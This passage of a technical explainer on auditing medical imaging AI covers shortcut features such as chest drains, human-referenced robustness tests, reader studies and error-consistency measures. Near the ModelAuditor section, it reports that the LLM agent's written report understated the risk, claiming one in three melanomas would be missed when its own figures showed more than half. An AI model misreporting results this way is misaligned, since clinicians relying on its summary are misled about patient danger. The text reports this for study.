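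Dawood, Branson and colleagues used both checks in a large study of cancer slides, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in March 2026. They examined models that predict a tumour's molecular features, such as mutations, from microscope images of the tissue. Doctors normally need a laboratory test to identify these features. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the university's press account, which Technology Networks published as *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*.

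Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model could therefore learn to recognise tumours with MSI and report them as having BRAF mutations. If an auditor tests the model only on tumours with MSI, this shortcut can't help it distinguish between patients, so any remaining accuracy must come from other information. According to the press account, which does not give the scores, accuracy fell substantially within such subgroups.

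TU Dresden (2025) describes a colorectal cancer model that predicts many molecular features at once. The model matched and sometimes outperformed models built for a single feature, but a researcher on the project said it recognised visual patterns shared by several mutations instead of identifying each mutation separately.

The Warwick study used tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks, as its baseline. On certain tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, against about 75% for grade alone, so a routine rating already provided most of that accuracy. The gain of roughly five points might still be useful, but it is much less impressive than the headline accuracy suggests. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, study leader Fayyaz Minhas argues that such tools should not be seen as replacements for molecular testing until evaluation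 standards improve.

MSI may still be a useful feature even if the model's score falls among patients with the same MSI result. As with body fat in the heart scans, its value depends on what the model's users already know. If a doctor already has the patient's MSI result, only the score among patients with the same result shows whether the model adds anything.

### Estimating how much of the score a feature explains

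Strata give several scores, but an auditor may want a single figure for how much of a model's performance depends on one feature. A method called removal via balancing gives one by reweighting the test images until the feature no longer predicts the label. Each image gets the weight

w = 1 / P(Y | A)

where P(Y | A) is the probability of the image's label given its attribute. In the pneumothorax test set, 50 of the 850 images with drains are negative, so each of those counts as 850/50 = 17 images. Each positive image with a drain counts as only 850/800 = 1.06. After the same calculation for images without drains, 42.5% of both the positive and the negative totals have a drain, so the drain says nothing about the diagnosis. The auditor then recalculates the AUROC and works out the share of the model's advantage over chance that has disappeared:

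Share explained = (AUROC before − AUROC after) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

The invented classifier's AUROC falls from 0.89 to about 0.60, so drains explain 75% of its advantage over chance. This figure depends heavily on the 50 negative images with drains, and a few wrong labels among them would change it noticeably.

The method's developers applied it to networks that predict a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin lesions. These networks had an AUROC of about 0.78 on images from hospitals outside the training data. The developers grouped similar images and compared the group the model most often classified as male with the one it most often classified as female. The obvious difference was hair. They then balanced hair between the sexes in the training images, retrained the networks, and found another candidate signal, stickers. Together, the signals they identified explained only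 about 44% of the performance.

The share explained by a feature does not show that the model used that feature. If patients with drains are also usually X-rayed with a portable machine, balancing the data for drains partly balances it for machines too, and we cannot tell from the result which of them the model was using.

Balancing is also hard to interpret when a feature, such as age, is both a confounder and a true sign of disease. Melanoma is more common in older people, so balancing age in the test set removes legitimate evidence along with any bias from how a clinic chose its patients. One approach is to train several versions of a model that encode age to different degrees, then compare their accuracy and their fairness between age groups. If stronger encoding makes the model less fair without making it much more accurate, age is probably acting as a shortcut. If accuracy also rises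 considerably, specialists have to decide whether the gain comes from the disease or from how the data were collected.

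## Testing reliability under changes that people tolerate

Making a chest X-ray slightly blurrier or darker should not change whether a model reports a collapsed lung. This tolerance expectation needs a limit, since no model can read a completely black image. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the limit on human decisions. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. Their test needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can run it without access to the parameters.

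### Choosing the changes

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, to choose which changes to test. The checklist covers the light sources, the medium that light passes through, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. Each entry pairs a property of one of these with a way it can go wrong. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus.

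The researchers dropped entries that no change to a single image can reproduce, such as those about timing or the number of cameras. This left 954 of 1,470 entries. Of the 50 image transformations they reviewed from two standard software collections, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They kept one transformation per entry, which gave a final list of eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

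A hospital would have a different list of changes to test. Frost on the lens matters for a car but not for an X-ray machine, where underexposure or patient movement is more likely.

### Measuring visual change

The strength setting of a transformation is a poor guide to its effect on the viewer. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a photograph that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore compare the original image x with the altered image x′ and calculate the visual change, Δv:

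Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality, estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image as a fraction of what they could extract from the original. A value above 1 means the change improved the image. A second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies changes too faint to see. Visual change runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, when all visual information is gone.

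Visual information fidelity (VIF) suits noise, blur and changes in brightness, contrast or colour, but not rotation or a new camera angle, which move things around in the image. It also relies on the statistics of natural scenes, so an auditor of X-ray models should first check that its scores agree with what radiologists see.

### Two requirements

Correctness-preservation is the requirement that the model should be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, provided the visual change stays within a limit t_c:

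accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on original images

Prediction-preservation concerns whether the model gives an image the same label before and after the change. It has its own limit, t_p. An unaltered image always keeps its label, so a comparison with the originals would demand 100%. The baseline is instead the share of labels that the model keeps under the mildest changes:

share of labels kept with Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share kept under the mildest changes

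This second requirement needs no correct labels, so a hospital could check it on new images that nobody has diagnosed yet.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs, each brightened by two different amounts. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it meets the first requirement. But its labels stay the same for only five of the six altered images, compared with all three of the most mildly altered ones, so it fails the second.

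A model that labels every image "not a car" would meet both requirements, because altering the images would not lower its accuracy or change its labels. The requirements are therefore useful only for a model that already does well on unaltered images.

### Where people start to make mistakes

To find the two limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose between "car" and "not a car". The short exposure limits how long the brain can process the picture, which makes the comparison with a network fairer. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of the eight transformations. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

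The researchers then sorted the answers by amount of visual change and set t_c at the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images. They calculated t_p similarly, using the consistency of people's answers. They did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of much lower-resolution images.

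| Change | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

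People could still pick out cars after blur had removed nearly all the visual information, at least as VIF measures it.

The limits depend partly on the size of the experiment. With few participants, only a large drop in accuracy is statistically significant, so the limit rises and the model has to withstand larger changes. An auditor who can recruit only a handful of radiologists could set too strict a requirement for this reason alone.

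The limits also do not carry over from one set of images to another. For JPEG compression, t_c is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images already look blurry, so people tolerate less further loss. But the contrast limit for predictions rises from 0.28 on ImageNet to 0.86 on CIFAR-10, so there is no simple way to convert limits between the two datasets. Hu and colleagues accept that each limit holds only for the same task and the same kind of image. Within ImageNet, they re-estimated the limits from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference from the full results. This is mild evidence that the limits are stable within ImageNet, since each subset is part of the full data it is compared with.

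A medical task differs even more from recognising cars. Blur would hide the faint edge of a collapsed lung long before it hid a car. The limit for such a task has to come from specialists looking at the relevant images, as in experiments where radiologists read blurred mammograms.

### Why a margin of zero is too strict

To test a model, the software repeatedly draws batches of images, alters them within the limit and calculates the gap, which is the score on the baseline images minus the score on the altered ones. It then adds 1.645 standard errors to get an upper bound that the true gap should exceed only 5% of the time. Hu and colleagues pass a model only if this bound is zero or less. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the results were as follows, with a margin of 0.01 added here for comparison:

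| Requirement | Gap | Standard error | Upper bound | Margin of 0 | Margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0145 | Fail | Fail |
| Prediction-preservation | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | Fail | Pass |

None of the 13 models in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues found this unsurprising because developers had not trained the models on the full range of changes. But the rule would also usually fail a model that is exactly as accurate on altered images as on originals. To pass, a model's estimated drop in accuracy must be at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, which happens by chance in only 5% of tests when the true drop is zero. A larger test shrinks the standard error but leaves that 5% unchanged. To pass reliably, a model would have to be more accurate on altered images than on originals.

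The usual remedy, familiar from drug trials that aim to show a new treatment is no worse than an old one, is to choose a margin δ in advance and pass the model if the upper bound is at most δ. A model with no true gap then passes with probability

Φ(δ / standard error − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.0061, this is about 50%, so the test is still too small. Raising it to 90% requires a standard error of about 0.0034. If the model is 99.5% accurate, that takes roughly 850 original images and as many altered ones. If it is 90% accurate, it takes about 15,400 of each. An analysis that uses the pairing between each original and its altered copy would usually need fewer.

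The zero margin also hides large differences between models. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10, yet all these drops get the same verdict. A drop of 8 points is a real weakness, but one of 0.1 may not matter.

The right margin depends on how much harm the extra errors would do, and it often shouldn't be applied to accuracy. The drain detector could miss every collapsed lung in an emergency department and still be 98% accurate, so a model that stopped detecting them there could pass with a margin of 0.02. Separate margins for sensitivity and specificity would prevent this.

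An auditor should also check how the standard error was calculated. Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images and defined the error by how much the results varied between batches. Drawing 2,000 batches would measure that variation more precisely but wouldn't reduce it, because redrawing the same images adds no information. Only larger batches, with enough different images to fill them, reduce the error.

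But the reported error is too small for batches of 50, in which a single mistake changes the accuracy by two percentage points. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the altered ones. The standard formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/50), gives errors of 0.0097 and 0.0135. Combined, they give 0.017, almost three times the reported 0.0061. The same calculation for prediction-preservation gives 0.013, which raises the upper bound to 0.023. ResNet50 would then fail both requirements even with a margin of 0.01.

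### Results across the whole range

Hu and colleagues argue that testing prediction-preservation reveals faults that accuracy misses, but their main example doesn't support this because at least one of its figures must be wrong. They report that a CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.4% of the original images and 96.6% of the JPEG-compressed versions, but kept the same label on only 93.7%. Those accuracies imply that the network was right both before and after compression on at least 96.0% of the images, and it must have kept its label on all of those.

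A larger experiment by some of the same researchers, with 16 categories instead of two, provides better evidence. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 kinds of change on 7,718 people. Under Gaussian noise, one network was more accurate than another across the range but less consistent. With more than two categories, a network can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting its accuracy.

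This experiment has no cut-off. The researchers plotted accuracy at every level of visual change from 0 to 1, for people and for each network, and compared the areas under the curves with two scores:

Human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under people's curve)

Superiority = (area by which the network leads people) / (area under the network's curve)

If people average 0.80 across the range and their lead over the network averages 0.20, the first score is 0.75. Only the second score counts a network's advantage over people on very noisy images, so that advantage cannot offset a weakness on mildly noisy images in the first score.

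None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy across the whole range of Gaussian noise. Three matched people's consistency, including the largest version of DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. These three were also more accurate than people when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where the noise hides almost everything. The gaps between networks and people were widest for blur. These results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how newer networks compare with people.

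The comparison is a little unfair to people because no participant saw both versions of a photograph. Their consistency figure therefore includes disagreement between participants as well as the effect of the change. This helps explain why every network was more consistent than people when the noise was faint.

Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, leaves out much of the range of possible visual change. It applies each change at five fixed strengths. For motion blur, these cover a third of the range, compared with 97% in the new test. Two networks with nearly the same benchmark accuracy under Gaussian noise performed differently when tested across the full range.

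Auditors can use the experiment's results to reduce human testing. People coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, and with five kinds of blur, so testing them on one kind of noise and one kind of blur can stand in for testing them on the rest. The model still needs testing on each kind, because most networks handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise, though people did equally well with both.

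Retraining can narrow the gap. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images, its average accuracy under glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The training images covered the same kinds of change as the test, so this does not show that the network would be more accurate under a kind of change it was not trained on.

A car's camera system has to locate pedestrians as well as recognise them. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to such tasks by testing location and classification separately. A detector's precision is its precision at locating objects multiplied by its precision at classifying the objects it has located. The paper compares two detectors that both had an average precision of 0.39 for finding people. On a scale from 0 to 1, one met the location requirement to a degree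 of 0.77 and the classification requirement to a degree of 0.84, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. From these scores, a developer would know which part of each detector to improve.

A detector that meets both requirements also meets the one for the whole task, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose fog lowers a detector's precision at locating people from 0.9 to 0.8 but raises its precision at classifying them from 0.8 to 0.9. The product is still 0.72, so a test of the whole task would miss the drop in locating precision.

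### Stable predictions from the wrong feature

The drain detector could pass every blur test. If the blur is mild enough for a radiologist to see the edge of the lung, the drain will be visible too, so the detector's answers won't change. It may even look more robust than a model that uses the edge, because it will keep working when blur hides the edge completely. Choosing models by their robustness to blur could therefore favour one that relies on a shortcut.

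An auditor can learn more about a model's features from a failure than from a pass. If noise that radiologists barely notice sharply lowers a model's score, the model probably depends on fine detail that radiologists do not need. This detail could be the noise pattern of one scanner, which would be a shortcut, or a real sign of disease that people cannot see. The test cannot distinguish between the two, so the auditor puts the detail on the undecided list.

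### An agent that chooses the changes

Working through a hazard checklist takes time and expertise. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, present ModelAuditor, which hands much of this work to a large language model. The published version uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though users can replace it with another model. An audit goes as follows:

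1. The agent asks the user about the task, the patients and the equipment at the place of use.
2. Two instances of the language model, a proposer and a critic, exchange arguments until they settle on the measures of performance.
3. They do the same to choose from a catalogue of 22 simulated changes, such as different lighting, zoom or image compression, and to set the strength of each.
4. Ordinary software applies the changes, by default to a 10% sample of the data, and calculates the results.
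5. The language model writes a report, suggests how to retrain the model and answers questions.

The whole process takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar. Kuhn and Buettner found that the agent's choice of measures always agreed with published expert guidelines. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent's instructions summarize those guidelines.

In one test, ModelAuditor was given a melanoma classifier and told that rural clinics would use it with smartphone photographs. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the agent's report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. But a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half of them, and the classifier was already missing 41% before the change. A user who read only the text would have underestimated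 the danger, so someone should check the report against the figures.

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained networks using the agent's suggestions. In one experiment, they tested networks for detecting cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. For comparison, they trained the same networks either without altered images or with AutoAugment, a general-purpose set of alterations. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in per cent.

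| Network | Familiar hospitals, no alterations | New hospital, no alterations | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| VGG-19 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Vision transformer | 98.3 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 88.4 |

The suggestions helped every network. The preprint reports that the networks regained up to 15% of the lost accuracy on these slides, but this figure appears to be the vision transformer's gain of 14.7 percentage points. The networks recovered between 29% and 70% of the lost accuracy. Much of that came from using altered images at all, since AutoAugment also did far better than no alterations. ModelAuditor's lead over AutoAugment was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only for ResNet-50.

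On chest X-rays from a new source, the AUROCs for AutoAugment and ModelAuditor differed by less than 0.01. The case for tailored changes is stronger for skin images from a new clinic. On those images, AutoAugment lowered the AUROC of three of the four networks and ModelAuditor lowered none, although ModelAuditor barely changed the vision transformer's AUROC.

The two instances choose the strength of each simulated change through their exchange. In one audit, the proposals for JPEG quality ranged from 65 to 100, and the instances settled on 85 to 95 because the user had said the images were similar in quality. No experiment with readers supports that range. An auditor could let the agent suggest which changes to test, then ask specialists at what strength they begin to make mistakes. The catalogue also contains no chest drains, surgical ink or hospital lettering, so the auditor would have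 to create those changes separately.

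## Comparing the model with human readers

Hu and colleagues used people's decisions to set a limit on how much blur a model must withstand. An auditor can also use specialists' decisions to check whether a model relies on the same evidence as the specialists. This requires a reader study, in which specialists judge a fixed set of images under controlled conditions.

Most reader studies compare only how often the model and the specialists are right, which would not expose a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. A radiologist who looks for the edge of the lung, but misses the faintest edges, could have the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) as that model. To tell the radiologist and the model apart, researchers can remove some of the information from the images and see whose answers change.

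### Ten radiologists and five networks

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this with mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. They used 720 exams, each with at least four images showing both breasts from two angles. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign lesion, and the other 1,022 had not been biopsied. The exams and most of the set-up came from an earlier reader study, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019), *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*.

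Makino and colleagues blurred the exams with a filter that weakens fine detail and leaves broad patterns of light and dark. They used nine levels, from no blur up to a filter that affects details about 4 mm across on the breast. Ten radiologists each read all 720 exams and decided for each breast whether it contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random blur level, because someone who has seen the sharp version may remember the lesion. On average, each radiologist read 80 exams at each level.

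The researchers ran five networks on all nine versions of every exam, because a trained network retains nothing from the images it is tested on. The five networks had the same design but started training from different random values. A second design led to the same conclusions.

### Separating the blur from everything else

A radiologist's answers at two blur levels are hard to compare directly, because they concern different exams. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic model to the answers:

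P(reader says "malignant") = σ(b_g + μ_n + γ_s,g + ν_r,g)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −1 gives 27%. The four terms have the following jobs:

| Term | Depends on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| b_g | Type of lesion (g) | Removes differences in how readily readers call each type malignant |
| μ_n | Case (n) | Removes the effect of one breast looking more suspicious than another |
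| ν_r,g | Reader (r) and type of lesion | Removes a reader's habit of saying "malignant" more or less often than others |
| γ_s,g | Blur level (s) and type of lesion | Measures the effect of the blur |

If γ falls as the blur increases, readers are calling fewer lesions malignant, but not necessarily making more errors. The researchers therefore also measured how well the answers separated malignant cases from the rest, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They used the fitted model to get estimates for the exam versions each radiologist had not seen.

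The equation assumes that a given blur level has the same effect on every reader. If that level of blur badly affected three radiologists and did not affect seven others, γ would show only a moderate average effect.

### Results for two types of lesion

Makino and colleagues analysed two types of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft-tissue lesions are larger and include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue.

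A network could do worse on blurred mammograms because it relies on detail that blurring removes, or just because it wasn't trained on blurred images. To separate these explanations, the researchers also trained networks on images with the same blur as the test images.

| Reader | Microcalcifications | Soft-tissue lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Worse with blur | Almost no change |
| Networks trained on sharp images | Worse with blur | Worse with blur |
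| Networks trained on blurred images | Still worse, by slightly less | Separated cases about as well as without blur |

For microcalcifications, blur removed information that both radiologists and networks needed. The radiologists got steadily worse over the milder levels of blur and then levelled off, while the networks held steady at first and got worse as blur increased. The researchers did not think this difference was enough to conclude that radiologists and networks used different features.

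For soft-tissue lesions, the networks trained on sharp images relied on fine detail, while the radiologists did not. After training on blurred images, the networks no longer needed that detail either, so most of their earlier drop in performance on blurred images came from unfamiliarity with blur. The conclusion holds even without the blur levels that are too mild for radiologists to notice.

This result rests on only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases. Ten radiologists read each case once, and their readings were spread over nine levels, so each level had about 33 readings. If radiologists detect 60% of such lesions, the 95% interval at one level is roughly ±17 percentage points, and accounting for repeated readings of the same lesions would widen it. The radiologists may therefore have lost some accuracy that the study was too small to detect.

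### How pooling hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. Invented sensitivities for 100 malignant lesions of each type show how it can happen:

| Lesions | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, blurred | Network, sharp | Network, blurred |
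|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microcalcifications | 80% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 100 soft-tissue lesions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| All 200 | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |

The bottom row suggests that blur affects the model and the radiologists in the same way, but it doesn't match the radiologists' results for either type of lesion. It combines their larger loss on microcalcifications with their stable performance on soft-tissue lesions, which hides the difference between the two.

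If radiologists and networks read the same cases, pooling sensitivities can hide a difference like this, but it cannot reverse a difference that has the same direction in both groups. A reversal can occur only if the two read different mixes of cases, for example if the radiologists' blurred exams contained far more microcalcifications than the network's. Assigning blur levels at random makes such an imbalance unlikely in a large study.

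If an auditor splits the cases as finely as possible, the groups soon become too small. Makino and colleagues therefore put masses, asymmetries and distortions into one group, soft-tissue lesions. They kept microcalcifications separate because radiologists have to inspect a small area closely to assess them, whereas soft-tissue lesions require a wider view.

### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

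In a second study, seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without blur, including all those with cancer. When they judged a breast malignant, they drew boxes around up to three of the most suspicious regions in each view. The researchers then blurred the inside of the boxes, everything outside them, or the whole image, and ran the networks trained on sharp images.

For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes had about the same effect as mild blur everywhere, so the networks were mostly using fine detail in the places that radiologists found suspicious. Under stronger blur, the areas outside the boxes mattered too. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes did about as much damage as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them did less.

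The boxes had a fixed size and covered a small part of each image, so blurring the area outside them changed far more of the image. A large mass may also have extended beyond its box. A fairer comparison would be to blur a region of the same size elsewhere in the breast.

Even if the networks do use tissue far from the lesion, this isn't necessarily a shortcut, because that tissue may contain real evidence. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* describes training people to recognise a "global gist signal of cancer", which it distinguishes from visible cancers. The network in that study had trouble telling mammograms with this signal from normal ones, so Makino and colleagues' networks may not have been using it.

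### Features that readers can do without

In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the fine detail that networks used for soft-tissue lesions "spurious". They reasoned that more robust features must exist because radiologists did equally well without this detail. The 2022 version drops the word "spurious" and concludes only that radiologists and networks use different features.

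The radiologists' stability shows that another sufficient feature exists, but not that the networks' feature is invalid. Suppose a mass has an irregular border and a dense centre, and either is enough for a diagnosis. If blur hides the border, the radiologist can diagnose the mass from its centre. The border is still evidence of cancer, and the radiologist may even rely on it whenever it is visible and use the centre only when it isn't.

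The preprint suggests that the networks relied on the borders of lesions and the radiologists on the bright areas within them. Nobody tested this, but radiologists treat an irregular border as a warning sign, so the networks would have been using an expected feature. However, dense breast tissue often hides borders, so the networks might miss more cancers in women with dense breasts. The remedy would be to train them to use the interior of lesions as well, rather than to stop them using borders, as one would if borders were a shortcut.

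Erasing a chest drain from an image also leaves a good radiologist's answer unchanged, while the score of a model that relies on the drain falls sharply. The drain is a shortcut because doctors insert it after the diagnosis, and the radiologist's unchanged answer doesn't strengthen that argument. There is no similar argument yet for the detail in mammograms, so it belongs on the list of undecided features.

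### Whether they fail on the same images

Researchers can also compare a model with human readers without altering any images, by checking whether the model and the readers make mistakes on the same images. They compare mistakes because two accurate judges will agree on most images whatever features they rely on. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) gives the example of two judges who are each 95% accurate and are both right on 90% of images even if they never make the same mistake.

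Error consistency is the agreement beyond what the two accuracies predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it in two steps. If the judges have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the images:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa (κ) then compares this with the agreement they actually reach:

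κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two judges are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images (0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82). If they actually agree in this way on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On 1,000 images, each judge makes 100 mistakes, and 40 of those are on the same images, compared with 10 expected by chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the share of answers one judge copies from the other, here a third, with the rest given independently.

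In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues found an average error consistency (κ) of 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The networks were much more consistent with one another, and two with different designs reached 0.793 on another set of images. An auditor therefore can't replace the human readers with a second network, because it may well make the same mistakes as the first.

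There are several ways to misread κ:

- People differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports values from 0.150 to 0.812 between pairs of ten people, with an average of 0.489. The model's κ with readers means little without the readers' κ with each other.
- Unequal accuracy puts a ceiling on κ. If a model is 95% accurate and a reader 80%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if every one of the model's mistakes is also one of the reader's.
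- The measure counts only right and wrong. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out, two judges who give different wrong answers still count as agreeing.
- Pooling can create consistency. Suppose two judges are each right on 60% of positive images and all negative ones, and their errors on the positives are independent. If half the images are positive, κ over the whole set is 0.25, because both make all their mistakes on positives.

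Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per judge and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%. With 400 images, the 95% interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. Medical reader studies rarely meet these conditions. In Makino and colleagues' exams, a reader who never reported cancer would be right on 96% of breasts, and the 62 cancers are too few to analyse on their own.

Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, the drain detector and the radiologists would miss many of the same small, untreated pneumothoraces, the detector because there is no drain and the radiologists because a small pneumothorax is hard to see.

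Blur can also make a model's errors more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred everyday images before giving them to a large network, and its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The people had seen each image unblurred, but for only 200 milliseconds, and Wolff and colleagues argue that human vision filters out fine detail when viewing is that brief. The result doesn't justify blurring mammograms, because radiologists can study them for minutes and zoom in.

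### Vision-language models and radiologists

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Many comparisons of these models with radiologists measure only accuracy. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult cases to four radiologists, four trainees and five commercial models. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The trainees' reported scores can't all be correct, because their overall score is below the 53% to 58% they scored on each of the three kinds of scan, but they beat every model either way.

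The researchers tested the models in August 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The result also doesn't show why the models failed. A model could miss a rare disease because it identified the findings on the scan incorrectly, or because it didn't connect the correct findings to the disease. Giving it a radiologist's written description of the same scan would help distinguish these two causes.

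High scores can be just as hard to interpret, because the text of a question may give away the answer. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* used 233 questions with images from Japan's radiology board examination. OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports a later test of models from late 2025. Images gave GPT-5.1 no statistically significant benefit and the Claude models a modest one. Gemini 3 Pro was better at interpreting the images, and radiologists who rated the answers gave few low marks to its descriptions of the findings. These results don't show how well radiologists would do from the text alone, which would reveal how much of the exam requires looking at the image.

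Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested more directly whether models use the image. They asked models a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray, then repeated it with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same in one version of the test and was the opposite in the other. A perfect reader would keep the same answer in the first case and change it in the second.

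| Model | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so the changes had little to do with the disease. The other three models used the image, but each kept roughly half of its correct answers when those answers should have changed.

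Of the three radiologists in the same study, two read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. Someone who is right on 84% of both positive and negative images would be expected to change about 16% of answers in the first column and 84% in the second. Even the three models that used the image fell well short of this. The swap still can't show which part of the image a model uses. The drain detector would do well on it, because a new patient's X-ray also shows that patient's drain.

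### Designing a reader study

A study needs more readers when readers differ more from each other. If radiologists' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average accuracy of three radiologists has a standard error of about 3.5 points from this source alone, and the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Adding images will not reduce this error. A study with a single reader, such as the experiment in which one radiology resident read masked X-rays, can't measure how much readers vary. Readers should also include the people who will work with the model, since a breast-imaging specialist may need different features from a general radiologist.

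If the same person must read an original and its altered copy, the study needs a washout period, a gap long enough for the reader to forget the case. Several weeks is common, though readers may remember a striking image for longer. Half the readers should see the altered version first, so that practice does not favour one version. Makino and colleagues avoided these problems by showing each exam once, but had to estimate the missing readings with their model. If readers must describe how two images differ, as when dermatologists judge altered pictures of moles, they should see both together.

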